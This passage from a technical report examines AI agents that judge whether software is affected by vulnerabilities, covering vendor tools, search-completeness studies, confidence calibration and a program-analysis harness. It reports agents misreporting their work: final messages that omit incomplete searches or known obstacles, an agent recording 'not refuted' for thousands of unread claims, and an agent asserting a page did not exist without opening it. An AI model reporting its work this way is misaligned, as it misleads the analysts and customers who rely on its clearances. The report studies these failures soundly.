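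Most of the wrongly dismissed vulnerabilities were again in one category. The filter dismissed 33 of the 68 trust boundary violations that Semgrep found, but only seven of the other 1,205 real vulnerabilities. It handled weak cryptography and weak hashing much better than Claude Sonnet 4, which dismissed most such vulnerabilities in Xiong and Zhang's test. The two tests are not quite alike, because Semgrep raised no false alarms in those categories, but the contrast suggests that the choice of model and prompt matters as well as the type of flaw.

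A filter can't recover vulnerabilities that the scanner never reported, and Semgrep had already missed 142. A team that treats all 1,443 programs without a remaining warning as safe would wrongly clear 182 of them, or 12.6%.

### Tools already in use

Companies already sell agents that make not-affected claims. One is Red Hat's Exploit Intelligence, which reads the SBOM of a container image, plans a list of checks for a CVE, searches the code and returns a verdict with a written justification. If the verdict is a false alarm, the tool automatically generates a VEX file. Another Red Hat product, Trusted Profile Analyzer, then reads the file and silences the alert. Red Hat's release notes for Trusted Profile Analyzer 3.1 list Exploit Intelligence as generally available.

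Red Hat says the tool can "definitively determine" whether an application can reach and run the vulnerable function, but gives no error rate to support this. An analyst can check the justification but has little reason to open it once the alert is gone.

Red Hat built its tool on agent software from NVIDIA, which has also used an agent on its own container registry. NVIDIA's *Applying Generative AI for CVE Analysis at an Enterprise Scale*, from 2024, describes a version that used four Llama 3 models and made about 41 model calls per CVE. The agent processed a container with 20 CVEs in about five minutes. An analyst then reviewed each result and made a recommendation, and a colleague checked that recommendation before NVIDIA published the VEX document.

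That process gives people two chances to catch a wrong clearance. NVIDIA also used the analysts' corrections and approved exemptions to train the models further. This should help if the analysts are careful, but any wrong clearance they approve becomes a training example for the next version.

NVIDIA reported this system's speed in detail but not how often its verdicts were wrong. Elsewhere, NVIDIA described the accuracy as "matching the results of most human experts". That comparison is hard to interpret without a figure for the experts' own accuracy, and Shi and colleagues' labellers did not always agree with one another.

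The current version is a template that other companies can adapt. According to NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Analysis for Container Security*, last updated in April 2026, it uses four language-model agents. The first researches the CVE and the second examines the container. The third runs fixed checks, such as comparing package versions, and stops if the flaw clearly does not apply. In ambiguous cases, its language model analyses whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable code. The fourth agent assigns the VEX status. Incomplete analyses get the status "unknown", and NVIDIA tells users to have a security analyst vet all output. The template includes a benchmark data set and a command for running tests, so a customer could measure its errors, but NVIDIA gives no results.

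It also has an optional "relaxed" mode, in which the last agent leans towards "not reachable" or "requires configuration" instead of "vulnerable". Unless the agent's evidence also improves, this means fewer false alarms but more misses. Someone who receives the resulting VEX file would want to know which mode produced it.

Several of Shi's co-authors work at Red Hat, and the team's list of possible answers closely resembles the one in NVIDIA's template. But the team tested general coding agents, not either company's product. Exploit Intelligence could be better than Claude Opus 4.6 at this task or much worse, and a customer can't tell which from what Red Hat has written about it.

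## Do agents say when their search was incomplete?

When an agent says a system is not affected, its evidence is often a search that found nothing. That result supports the claim only if the search covered everything the question is about and would have found what the agent was looking for if it were there. The person relying on the claim often sees only the agent's final message, so it matters whether that message mentions what the search left out.

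### From "I found no call" to "there is no call"

Suppose an advisory names a vulnerable function, `unpack`, in a library called `archive`. An agent searches the application's main folder for calls to it:

```
grep -r "unpack(" src/
```

The command prints nothing. But the application also loads plugins from another folder, and one of them contains these lines:

```
from archive import unpack as u
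u(data)
```

The agent could truthfully write "I found no calls to `unpack` in `src`". If it shortens this to "the application doesn't call `unpack`", the supplier may publish an incorrect not-affected claim, and readers can't tell that the agent never searched the plugins.

Searching the plugins with the same command wouldn't have found the call, because the plugin uses the function under another name and the text "unpack(" never appears in it.

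Both gaps make an empty search weaker evidence that the project is unaffected. Let c be the share of the relevant code that the agent searches, and d the chance that it recognizes the call in code it does search. If there is only one call and it is equally likely to be anywhere in that code, the agent finds it with probability r = cd. Suppose the project is affected exactly when the call exists, and that the chance of this was 29.3% before the search. With d = 90% and full coverage, an empty search lowers that chance to 4%, as calculated earlier. If the agent searched only 60% of the code, r is 54% and the chance falls only to 16%. Both searches find nothing, so a reader who doesn't know c can't tell which figure applies.

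### An index or a highlights digest?

An agent can only report a gap in its search if it recognizes that gap. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models recognize incomplete evidence, using invented records and real documents. None of the questions concerned vulnerabilities.

Each question is about something the evidence doesn't mention. The right answer is "no" if the evidence is complete for the whole scope of the question, and "unknown" otherwise. One question is whether an invented conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. The model gets three titles, none of which contains the phrase. The right answer is "no" in the version where the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, and "unknown" in the version where they come from the "highlights digest". Other cases use evidence that is complete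 for the wrong scope, such as an index of the main track when the question covers all tracks.

The researchers tested three small or inexpensive models on 2,500 such pairs. They first gave the models a bare instruction, then spelled out the rule and asked them to reason step by step.

| Model | Instruction | Answered "no" when the evidence was insufficient | Answered "unknown" when "no" was justified |
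|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Bare | 37.2% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Rule and reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Bare | 40.8% | 11.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rule and reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Bare | 76.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Rule and reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% |

Telling a model to be cautious mostly replaced one kind of error with another. When the researchers expanded the rule to tell Qwen to answer "unknown" if in doubt, its unjustified "no" answers fell from 26.9% to 13.0%, but its unnecessary "unknown" answers rose from 13.2% to 30.6%.

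With the rule and reasoning, the models got both versions right in at least 94.9% of the pairs where the text stated whether a list was complete. They did badly when only the type of source, such as an "activity feed" or a "briefing summary", revealed that something was missing. Under the same instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "unknown" in 22.1% of those incomplete cases, Qwen in 16.0% and Gemma in 6.7%. These failures are the more worrying result for code review, because the output of a search command doesn't usually state what it leaves out.

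Results were similar with real documents. Min and colleagues asked whether a phrase appeared in any title in two collections of conference papers. With the rule and reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" in 98.1% of cases when it saw the complete index of only one collection, but in 27.8% when it saw a selection of titles from both.

A model's statement of what its evidence covers can be wrong in the same way as its verdict. Min and colleagues also asked models to state the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence, and to judge whether the evidence covered the full scope. In 45% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, the first mistake was in the description of the evidence.

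These figures don't show how often the answers were false, since an unjustified "no" may still be true. The researchers also decided the correct answers based on how they built each case, so we don't know how many people would treat an "activity feed" as incomplete. Larger models may do better, and an agent that runs its own search has more information than a model that receives a finished list.

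### How much agents read

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, tested some of the leading agents on searches that the agents ran themselves. Each task was to find every matching document in a large collection, such as all medical papers that report a particular drug reaction. The ten collections covered fact-checking, law, medicine and programming, and each held between 4,676 and 290,956 documents. About one document in 20 matched. Again, none of the tasks involved vulnerabilities.

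OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code, where it could hand documents to copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent did 100 runs, ten per task, on random halves of the collections.

| Agent | Recall | Returned documents that were right | Text processed, relative to the collection | Cost of one run of all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
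| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.8% | 64.9% | 6% | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.6% | 65.0% | 8% | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.9% | 60.9% | 256% | $317 |

All three agents had F1 scores of about 93% or 94% on samples of 100 documents, so they could judge documents well enough when they looked at them. They did worse on the large collections mainly because of how they searched.

The Codex agents usually read a small sample, wrote a program with rules for picking out matches, and ran it on everything else. In one run, GPT-6.1 Sol had to find contradictions in 290,956 pairs, each with a statement and a passage. Its program processed every pair, but the text of 287,809 of them never appeared in output that the model could read. The agent found 18% of the contradictions.

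The problem grew with the size of the collection. The two Codex agents had an average recall of 80% and 84% on a tenth of each collection, but only 48% and 53% on the full collections. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed above 80% because it usually had its sub-agents read the documents.

### What the final messages leave out

The researchers read the final messages of all 300 runs on the half-size collections. In 184 of the 200 Codex runs, the message did not acknowledge that the search might be incomplete. Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged this in 72 of its 100 runs. In another 27, it mentioned only a limitation of its method, such as filtering by keyword, and in one it mentioned neither.

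Codex agents admitted a gap in their search in 16 runs, 14 on the contradiction task and two on another fact-checking task. One agent wrote that "only 6,150 of 145,478 records were individually reviewed", which is exactly what a reader would need to know. No Codex agent admitted a gap in the 160 runs on the other eight tasks.

Not saying that the search was incomplete was fairly harmless on the two collections with the least text, where the Codex agents had read at least half of most documents and found most of the matches. On the other eight tasks, they had read that much of no more than 15% of the documents on average, and in 144 of the 160 final messages they didn't say that the search was incomplete.

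Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, and its warnings were usually justified, since it missed about 18% of the matches. But when 99 of 100 messages contain some kind of warning, readers can't tell which searches missed the most just by whether a warning is present.

An answer format that requires an entry for every item can also hide an incomplete search, because unchecked items may be recorded as negatives. In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to record whether the accompanying evidence refuted each of 25,252 claims. Near the end, it had logged verdicts on 2,467. Its program then entered "not refuted", with a confidence figure, for every claim without a verdict, including claims whose text the model had never seen. The agent missed 404 refuted claims, including 269 whose text it had never seen.

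An agent that writes a poor search rule may not realize what it has missed, but it usually knows about a missing file because it has tried to open it and seen the error. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that the two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra in two of the company's tests. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reproduces OpenAI's summary, which describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", meaning that the models had the information and left it out.

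OpenAI's tests were not about vulnerabilities either, but vulnerability investigations often run into similar obstacles, such as a failed build, an advisory page that doesn't load, or missing source code for a library. If an agent leaves the obstacle out of its report, the investigation looks finished even though it was blocked.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that agents can report obstacles when asked. But a company that runs the same models in another agent framework wouldn't automatically get those instructions. We also don't know whether the instructions would help with incomplete searches, because Zhang and colleagues tested earlier models.

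### Checking the search itself

People can check an agent's recorded actions against a list of places where it should have looked, rather than trust its final message. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) uses this method. One of its three parts, "Silence", contains questions about whether something happened, such as whether anyone wrote a report after an incident. Each question has a list of records the agent should check before it answers "no". The answer counts for 30% of the score and the search for 70%.

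Flynt tried it on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 39 Silence questions about an invented company's messages, tickets and documents. The average score was 0.42 out of 1 for the search and 0.36 for the answers. The same model averaged 0.49 for its answers without access to the records. If each answer was marked either right or wrong, that is 14 right answers with the records and 19 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that searching helped.

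In one case, the agent had to find out whether an employee named Jamie was involved in creating a wiki page on a certain date. The list contained 11 records, including the page itself. The agent never opened that page and answered that it did not exist. The search scored 0.273, which would equal three records out of 11, although Flynt elsewhere describes the coverage as zero.

Flynt then showed two other models the question and the agent's answer, but not the record of its search. They rated the answer 0.9 and 0.85, and one praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the company's wiki). A well-written account of a search is therefore poor evidence that the search took place.

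The framework can also determine coverage instead of leaving it to the agent. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that passed every document to a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna. Its recall was 80.8%, close to that of Claude Opus 5.5, and it cost $29 instead of $317. However, only 43.5% of the documents it returned were right. Users of such a program know that the model received every document, whatever the final message contains. The program still missed about a fifth of the matches, because a model can misjudge a document it has read.

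### Searching code is different

One of the ten tasks in *MExAS* does concern code. The agents had to search a collection of 6,109 solutions to programming problems for the 305 that an automatic judge had rejected for wrong answers or crashes. They could not see the judge's tests. In the run on the full collection, GPT-6.1 Sol tested the programs on the examples in the problem descriptions and mostly investigated those that failed. But 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed all the examples, and the agent missed 197 of those 221.

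Claude Opus 5.5 ran the same examples, then told its sub-agents that passing them was no evidence of correctness and had them read every program. It found 214 of the 221. It also flagged 207 programs that the judge had accepted, though some of these may have been faulty. Zhang and colleagues had another model review 33 of the agent's apparent false alarms on this task, and that model attributed 27 of them to errors in the data.

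Passing a few examples or surviving a few attempted attacks is weak evidence. Yet Codex did not mention in any of the audit's 20 runs on this task that its results might be incomplete.

The recall figures from *MExAS* count every missed document, but an agent needs only one working path to show that a system is affected, so the figures don't measure the share of vulnerable systems it would find. Suppose a project calls a vulnerable function in five places and an agent has a 63% chance of finding each call, independently of the others. The agent would miss all five less than 1% of the time, but if there were only one call, it would miss that call 37% of the time. In practice the misses won't be independent, since a search that misses one call because the function was renamed will probably miss others for the same reason.

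Reading only a small part of the material is also less of a problem in code. A contradiction can be worded in any number of ways, but an ordinary function call normally contains the function's name, and an agent can search every line of a large project for that name in seconds. If the search pattern allows for renaming and the program doesn't choose functions at run time, the search can find every call even though the model has read almost none of the code.

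There is also some evidence that agents recognize a gap in code when it is obvious. When Xiong and Zhang confined an agent to a single file, it gave "unknown" verdicts, and it could presumably see that it lacked the other files. The gap in the `unpack` example is less obvious because nothing in the empty output points to the plugins folder.

The greater difficulty with code is deciding what a complete search would cover. *MExAS* uses a fixed set of documents, so the researchers could count how many an agent had read. To find out whether an application ever calls `unpack`, an agent has to search the application's own files, its plugins, any other library that might make the call, code that the build generates, and configuration files that name functions to load. For some flaws, it also has to check the default settings, as in the MongoDB case, or names that arrive over the network while the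 program runs. Working out that list is a large part of the investigation, and an agent that leaves something out can still truthfully report that it searched everything on its list.

Recording a search doesn't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to decide what the search should have included. Flynt's software drafts its list of expected checks by watching an agent work, and a person then reviews the draft. Flynt warns that the draft will leave out any place the agent had no reason to visit, unless the reviewer adds it. If the software had drafted its list by watching the agent in the `unpack` example, the list would have included `src` but not the plugins, and the reviewer would have had to think of adding them.

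## Does an agent's stated confidence show which claims to doubt?

An analyst who can't tell what an agent's search left out might ask the agent how sure it is. Most language models will answer with a percentage. If agents reliably gave lower percentages when they were wrong that a system was not affected, the analyst could check the low-percentage claims first and spend less time on the rest.

### Calibration and discrimination

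An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its claims are true, so that 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well its stated confidence separates true claims from false ones. An agent can have either property without the other.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the claims into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of claims that are right:

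ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |average confidence in bin k − share right in bin k|

Here n_k is the number of claims in bin k, and n is the total. An ECE of 0.3 means the stated confidence is off by 30 percentage points on average.

For discrimination, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It compares a random right claim with a random wrong one:

AUROC = P(the right claim has the higher confidence) + ½ P(they tie)

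An AUROC of 1 means the agent stated higher confidence in every right claim than in any wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the agent tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

Suppose 90 of 100 systems are unaffected, and an agent says it is 90% sure that each one is unaffected. Its ECE is 0, which is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* about any forecaster that always states the average. An analyst with time to check ten of the claims would have to pick them at random and would find one wrong claim on average.

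A second agent states 99% confidence in the 90 right claims and 80% in the ten wrong ones. Its ECE is worse, at 0.089, because none of the claims it rated at 80% is right. But its AUROC is 1, so the analyst could find every mistake by checking the ten claims with the lowest confidence.

Choosing which claims to check therefore depends on discrimination, meaning how well the agent's stated confidence separates correct claims from wrong ones. Calibration matters when the analyst uses the percentage itself, for example to decide whether the chance that a system is affected is below a 1% limit.

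### Estimates before, during and after a task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of difficult changes to real code bases. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but not run the tests. The researchers collected estimates before the work began, during it, and after the second agent had seen the finished patch. In a variant of the last step, they told the agent to look for bugs first.

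| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After seeing the patch | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (AUROC 0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was far too high. Gemini 3 Pro solved 22% of the tasks, but the agent reviewing its patches estimated that 77% would succeed.

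The estimates made beforehand were slightly better at separating successes from failures, although the agent had less information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that the model could find the name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

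This result is statistically weak. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval for AUROC is 0.49 to 0.78 for estimates made before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 for those made after it. No model's difference is significant on its own. The early estimates did better for all three models, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if early and late estimates were equally likely to come out ahead for each model.

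Reviewers gave more realistic estimates when they looked for bugs. One patch added a field to a list in the OpenLibrary project, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another function would remove the field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. The patch failed. Reviews that looked for bugs cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

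Part of the improvement comes simply from lowering every estimate, which improves calibration whenever most attempts fail. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points for good patches and 12 points for bad ones, so it got no better at telling them apart. Gemini 3 Pro lowered its estimates by 5 points for good patches and 18 for bad ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 by 8 and 16, but those differences could be due to chance.

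Doubts that appeared during the work were not much help either. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that several Claude Sonnet models instead became more confident as they worked through an easier set of coding tasks. In that experiment, the working model gave the estimates itself, and all ten models were overconfident.

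Judging a patch differs from judging exploitability, although an agent that calls a patch correct has also looked for a problem and not found one. The overconfidence won't be the same size for "not affected" verdicts, because most of those verdicts are right, whereas most of these patches failed. About 89% of GPT-5.5's negative verdicts were right on the cases that Shi and colleagues collected, so an average confidence of 77% would have been too low.

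### Confidence over a long run

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. In the first task, agents answered 300 questions by looking up articles, with at most six steps per question. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly, and Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, answered 66%. But Gemini was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.25, compared with 0.13 for Qwen.

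A long run is often a sign of trouble. Among Qwen's runs, 77% of those that ended after three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the limit. Yet the agents did not lower their confidence estimates nearly enough as the steps went by. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by about 25 points in the early steps and 61 points in the late ones, though the late figure rests on only 13 estimates.

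In the second task, agents had up to 50 steps to find and move objects in a simulated household. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.53, while a simple formula that used only the number of steps taken reached 0.76. Llama-3.1-8B's forecasts scored 0.29, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so its more confident forecasts were more likely to be wrong.

Lin and colleagues then corrected the Llama forecasts with a formula fitted to the outcomes of other runs. The ECE fell to 0.000, but the AUROC rose only to 0.50. The corrected forecasts were almost all the same number, much like those of the agent that always gives 90%. Recalibration can correct the average forecast, but it can't add information that the original forecasts lacked.

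These tasks have nothing to do with vulnerabilities, and both household models are small. The question-answering task is a little closer to investigating a CVE, where an agent also has to look things up and decide when it has found enough. Lin and colleagues conclude that whether stated confidence adds anything has to be measured for each use, and they make no general claim about agents.

### What the percentage reflects

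A percentage may also measure something other than the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer knowledge questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and had to choose, without advance notice, between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know".

Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average, and the gap was about the same for models that reason at length before answering and models that don't.

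A gap like this could arise even if the percentage were an honest estimate. If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, the percentage will predict almost perfectly whether the model answers, but it will predict correctness only as well as the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Kumaran tested this explanation on the four models that don't reason at length. For these, the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option is a fairly good guide to correctness. After Kumaran removed the part of the stated confidence that this probability could account for, the remainder still predicted whether the model answered, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance.

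The test assumes that the option's probability captures most of what the model knows about the answer, and Kumaran considers that probability a much poorer guide in reasoning models. The questions involved no tools or code. If the result holds for agents, a high percentage beside a "not affected" verdict mostly means that the agent is willing to commit to the verdict, which the reader could already infer from the verdict itself.

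### Confidence in the security of code

For *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each write 12,000 short Python programs for 100 tasks that invite a security flaw. In a separate request, each model estimated the chance that each of its programs was secure. The researchers then ran the programs and tried to exploit them.

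The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.41 for Qwen, almost all of it from overconfidence. The comparison was partly unfair to the models, because the researchers told them to assume that the program worked but counted any program that failed its ordinary tests as insecure. Among programs that did work, the ECE was 0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.15 for Gemini and 0.29 for Qwen.

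Siddiq and colleagues write that when GPT-4o-mini is at least 80% confident, its code is insecure about a third of the time. Their own definition implies something worse. The third is a share of all its programs, and only 14% of all its programs were secure. Even if the model was highly confident about every secure program, at least 70% of its high-confidence programs were insecure. (Another of their tables has a lower figure for what seems to be the same setting, and with that figure the share is at least 55%.)

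The models were even worse calibrated when they wrote patches for 125 real vulnerabilities in larger projects, with an average ECE between 0.70 and 0.73. Many of the patches did not build, and among those that did, the ECE was about 0.5.

This experiment is the closest of these to judging exploitability, since the models had to estimate whether a flaw remained. But each model was judging code it had just written, and it didn't have to work out whether an attacker could reach an old flaw through somebody else's product. The models are also far weaker than current ones.

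### Leaving some claims open

An agent with low confidence in its answer can abstain, as static tools do when they report "unknown" and as SCARVA allows with its verdict "potentially affected". An analyst can get the same effect by accepting only claims above a chosen confidence threshold and investigating the rest. Raising the threshold lowers the coverage, which is the share of claims accepted. If correct claims tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, it also lowers the error rate among the accepted claims.

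The table shows an invented agent that makes 100 not-affected claims, ten of them wrong.

| Claims the analyst accepts | Coverage | Wrong clearances accepted | Error among accepted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 10 | 10% |
| Confidence of at least 90% | 80% | 4 | 5% |
| Confidence of at least 98% | 50% | 1 | 2% |

With an AUROC of 0.5, the error would stay at about 10% in every row, so the analyst's extra work wouldn't reduce it. Even with half of its claims left open, this fairly good agent doesn't meet a 1% error limit.

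*ObliVul* (2026) reports a curve of this kind for a program that detects vulnerable functions. The program's error generally rises as it answers more cases. But the program computes its confidence from a trained model's scores, so the result is weak evidence about the percentages an agent writes in its report.

The evidence is better that language models abstain at roughly the right times. In every combination of model and question set that Kumaran tested, the model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by between 3 and 26 percentage points. This helps only a little. Suppose an agent withholds 40% of its wrong not-affected claims and 20% of its right ones, a difference near the top of that range. If ten of its 100 claims are wrong, it withholds 22, and six of the remaining 78 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.7%.

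An agent also needs a realistic idea of its own chances of success. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming jobs, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost one. After a few failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the jobs and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting jobs as before and roughly broke even. All the models made sensible choices given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. An agent that is too sure of its verdicts may therefore not be cautious enough, even when told that wrongly clearing a system would have serious consequences.

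Sometimes the agent lacks information that only the user has, such as a customer's settings. A single confidence percentage doesn't show whether the agent is missing such information or finds the code hard to follow. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), agents stated separately how sure they were of their next action and how incomplete the request was, and they asked a question if the request seemed too incomplete. On household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, the agents' F1 score for asking at the right times was 73% higher than with a single confidence figure, averaged over five models.

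### How often leading models guess

Models differ widely in how readily they abstain. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis, the AI testing firm where they work, now publishes results for a revised version. One measure, the "hallucination rate", is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer.

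The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. In autumn 2026, the firm reported much higher rates for two other leading models at maximum effort. The rate was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November).

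The effort setting may matter too, since the October article gave 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

If two models each know the answer to 70% of the questions, the one with a rate of 59% will answer about 18% of all questions wrongly, and the one with a rate of 4% about 1%. The rate doesn't measure knowledge, though. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on the page, at 8%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%.

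The rate also doesn't predict how an agent will report on a search. Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on half of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, yet in the document searches described earlier it usually acknowledged that it might have missed something. Recalling a fact is a different task from investigating a code base, where the agent can look for the answer. But the figures do show that a customer can't assume a leading model will say when it doesn't know.

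### Not-affected claims remain unmeasured

No published study appears to have measured calibration or discrimination on not-affected claims. Shi and colleagues' collection is the closest to a suitable test, but their scoring counts "uncertain" as a failed run, so an agent gains nothing by abstaining. The collection is also small for this purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer than three wrong clearances per run, and an AUROC based on three mistakes can change a lot if the agent is confident about one of them. The cases come from three programming-language ecosystems, none of them JavaScript.

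A larger collection would still need a finer measure than the usual ECE. With ten equal bins, all claims between 90% and 100% confidence fall into the same bin, but enforcing a 1% limit on wrong clearances requires distinguishing between claims within that bin. Suppose an agent says 99% every time and is right 95% of the time. Its ECE is 0.04, lower than that of any language model's uncorrected confidence in the experiments above, but it makes five times as many wrong clearances as its stated confidence implies.

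## Can a program analyser decide instead of the agent?

An analyst who can't rely on an agent's verdict or stated confidence can instead have the agent do the preparatory work and a program analyser give the verdict. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* with a system called EVIDENT. It handles scanner warnings about Android kernel drivers, the code through which the operating system controls hardware such as the sound chip. EVIDENT's language model writes an analysis harness, a small C program that sets up the state in which the suspicious code would run. A program analyser called Eva then determines whether the reported error can occur in that harness, so the model itself never judges whether a warning is real.

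### Following every value at once

Eva is part of Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs. It uses abstract interpretation, which covers all of a program's executions together, whereas a test run covers only one. For each variable at each point in the program, Eva computes a set containing every value the variable could have there in any execution. If the exact set is too hard to compute, Eva uses a larger one that contains it.

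The manual, *The Eva plug-in* (Bühler, Cuoq and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a loop that runs 100 times and sometimes sets `y` to twice the current round number. Afterwards, `y` is an even number between 0 and 200. By default, Eva doesn't go through all the rounds, and reports that `y` is an even number between 0 and 256. If the program then divided by `y - 250`, Eva would raise a false alarm about division by zero. If it divided by `y - 300`, Eva would raise no alarm, and the user could rely on the division being safe.

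Unlike a call graph, this kind of analysis can sometimes show that no input triggers a flaw in code that the program runs. But Eva can't practically start at the beginning of a real driver, because it would have to analyse too much of the kernel before it reached the suspicious line. It has to start partway through, and the harness supplies the state that the skipped code would have created.

### A check that lets negative numbers through

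Li and colleagues' main example comes from an Android sound driver. In simplified form:

```
if (value > 16) return ERROR;   // value: 64-bit, set by the user
n = value;                      // n: 32-bit
for (i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = ...;             // items has 16 places, 0 to 15
```

The check rejects values above 16, which would take the loop outside the array, but it lets every negative number through. The next line copies the 64-bit value into a 32-bit variable, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits. The value −4,294,967,279 (−2^32 + 17) therefore passes the check and becomes 17, and the loop writes one place past the end of the array.

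Human reviewers and an earlier filter based on a language model had both dismissed this scanner warning. The manufacturer had already fixed the flaw in 2021 with a patch by Ahire in *asoc* that also rejects negative values.

An agent can make the same mistake in prose or in code. In prose, it might write that the check limits the value to 16, so the loop is safe. In a harness, it might set `value` to the range 0 to 16 because that is what the check seems to allow. Eva would then correctly prove the harness safe, but the harness would leave out the values that cause the error. The table shows the possible values as they pass through the code.

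| | Harness allows every 64-bit value | Harness allows only 0 to 16 | Every 64-bit value, patched driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| `value` at the start | −2^63 to 2^63 − 1 | 0 to 16 | −2^63 to 2^63 − 1 |
| `value` after the check | −2^63 to 16 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 16 |
| `n` | −2^31 to 2^31 − 1 | 0 to 16 | 0 to 16 |
| Highest place written | far beyond 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Result | alarm | no alarm (wrong) | no alarm |

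Eva gives the same result for the narrow harness as for the patched driver, but the limit comes from the driver's own code only in the patched driver.

Li and Pei (2025) suggest in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II* that such checks mislead models because code that contains a check is usually safe. A model may therefore treat the check as a sign of safety without working out whether it works. When Li and Pei simply asked OpenAI's o3-mini about 120 warnings in sound drivers, it dismissed 18 of the 22 real bugs.

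### From warning to verdict

EVIDENT takes its warnings from Suture, a research tool that tracks untrusted data through the kernel, or from a CodeQL query. Each warning gives the place where untrusted data enters, the path it takes, the line where the error could occur and the type of error. In the sound driver, the path runs from the user's input to `n`, then to `i`, then to the array.

The model looks up definitions and callers in the kernel's source code, chooses a function to start from and writes the harness. If the harness starts early in the chain of calls, it keeps more of the kernel's real behaviour but has to set up more of the kernel's state. If it starts late, the model has to build the objects that the skipped functions would have supplied.

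The model marks where untrusted values enter the harness, but it doesn't choose their range. The software lets each one take any value its type allows, so `value` can be any 64-bit number.

EVIDENT then checks the harness before using it. The June 2026 version of the paper describes four questions:

- Does the analysis reach the line named in the warning?
- Do the untrusted values still have their full range?
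- Does the analysis pass through the recorded steps of the data's path?
- Has the model fixed any other value that could affect the result?

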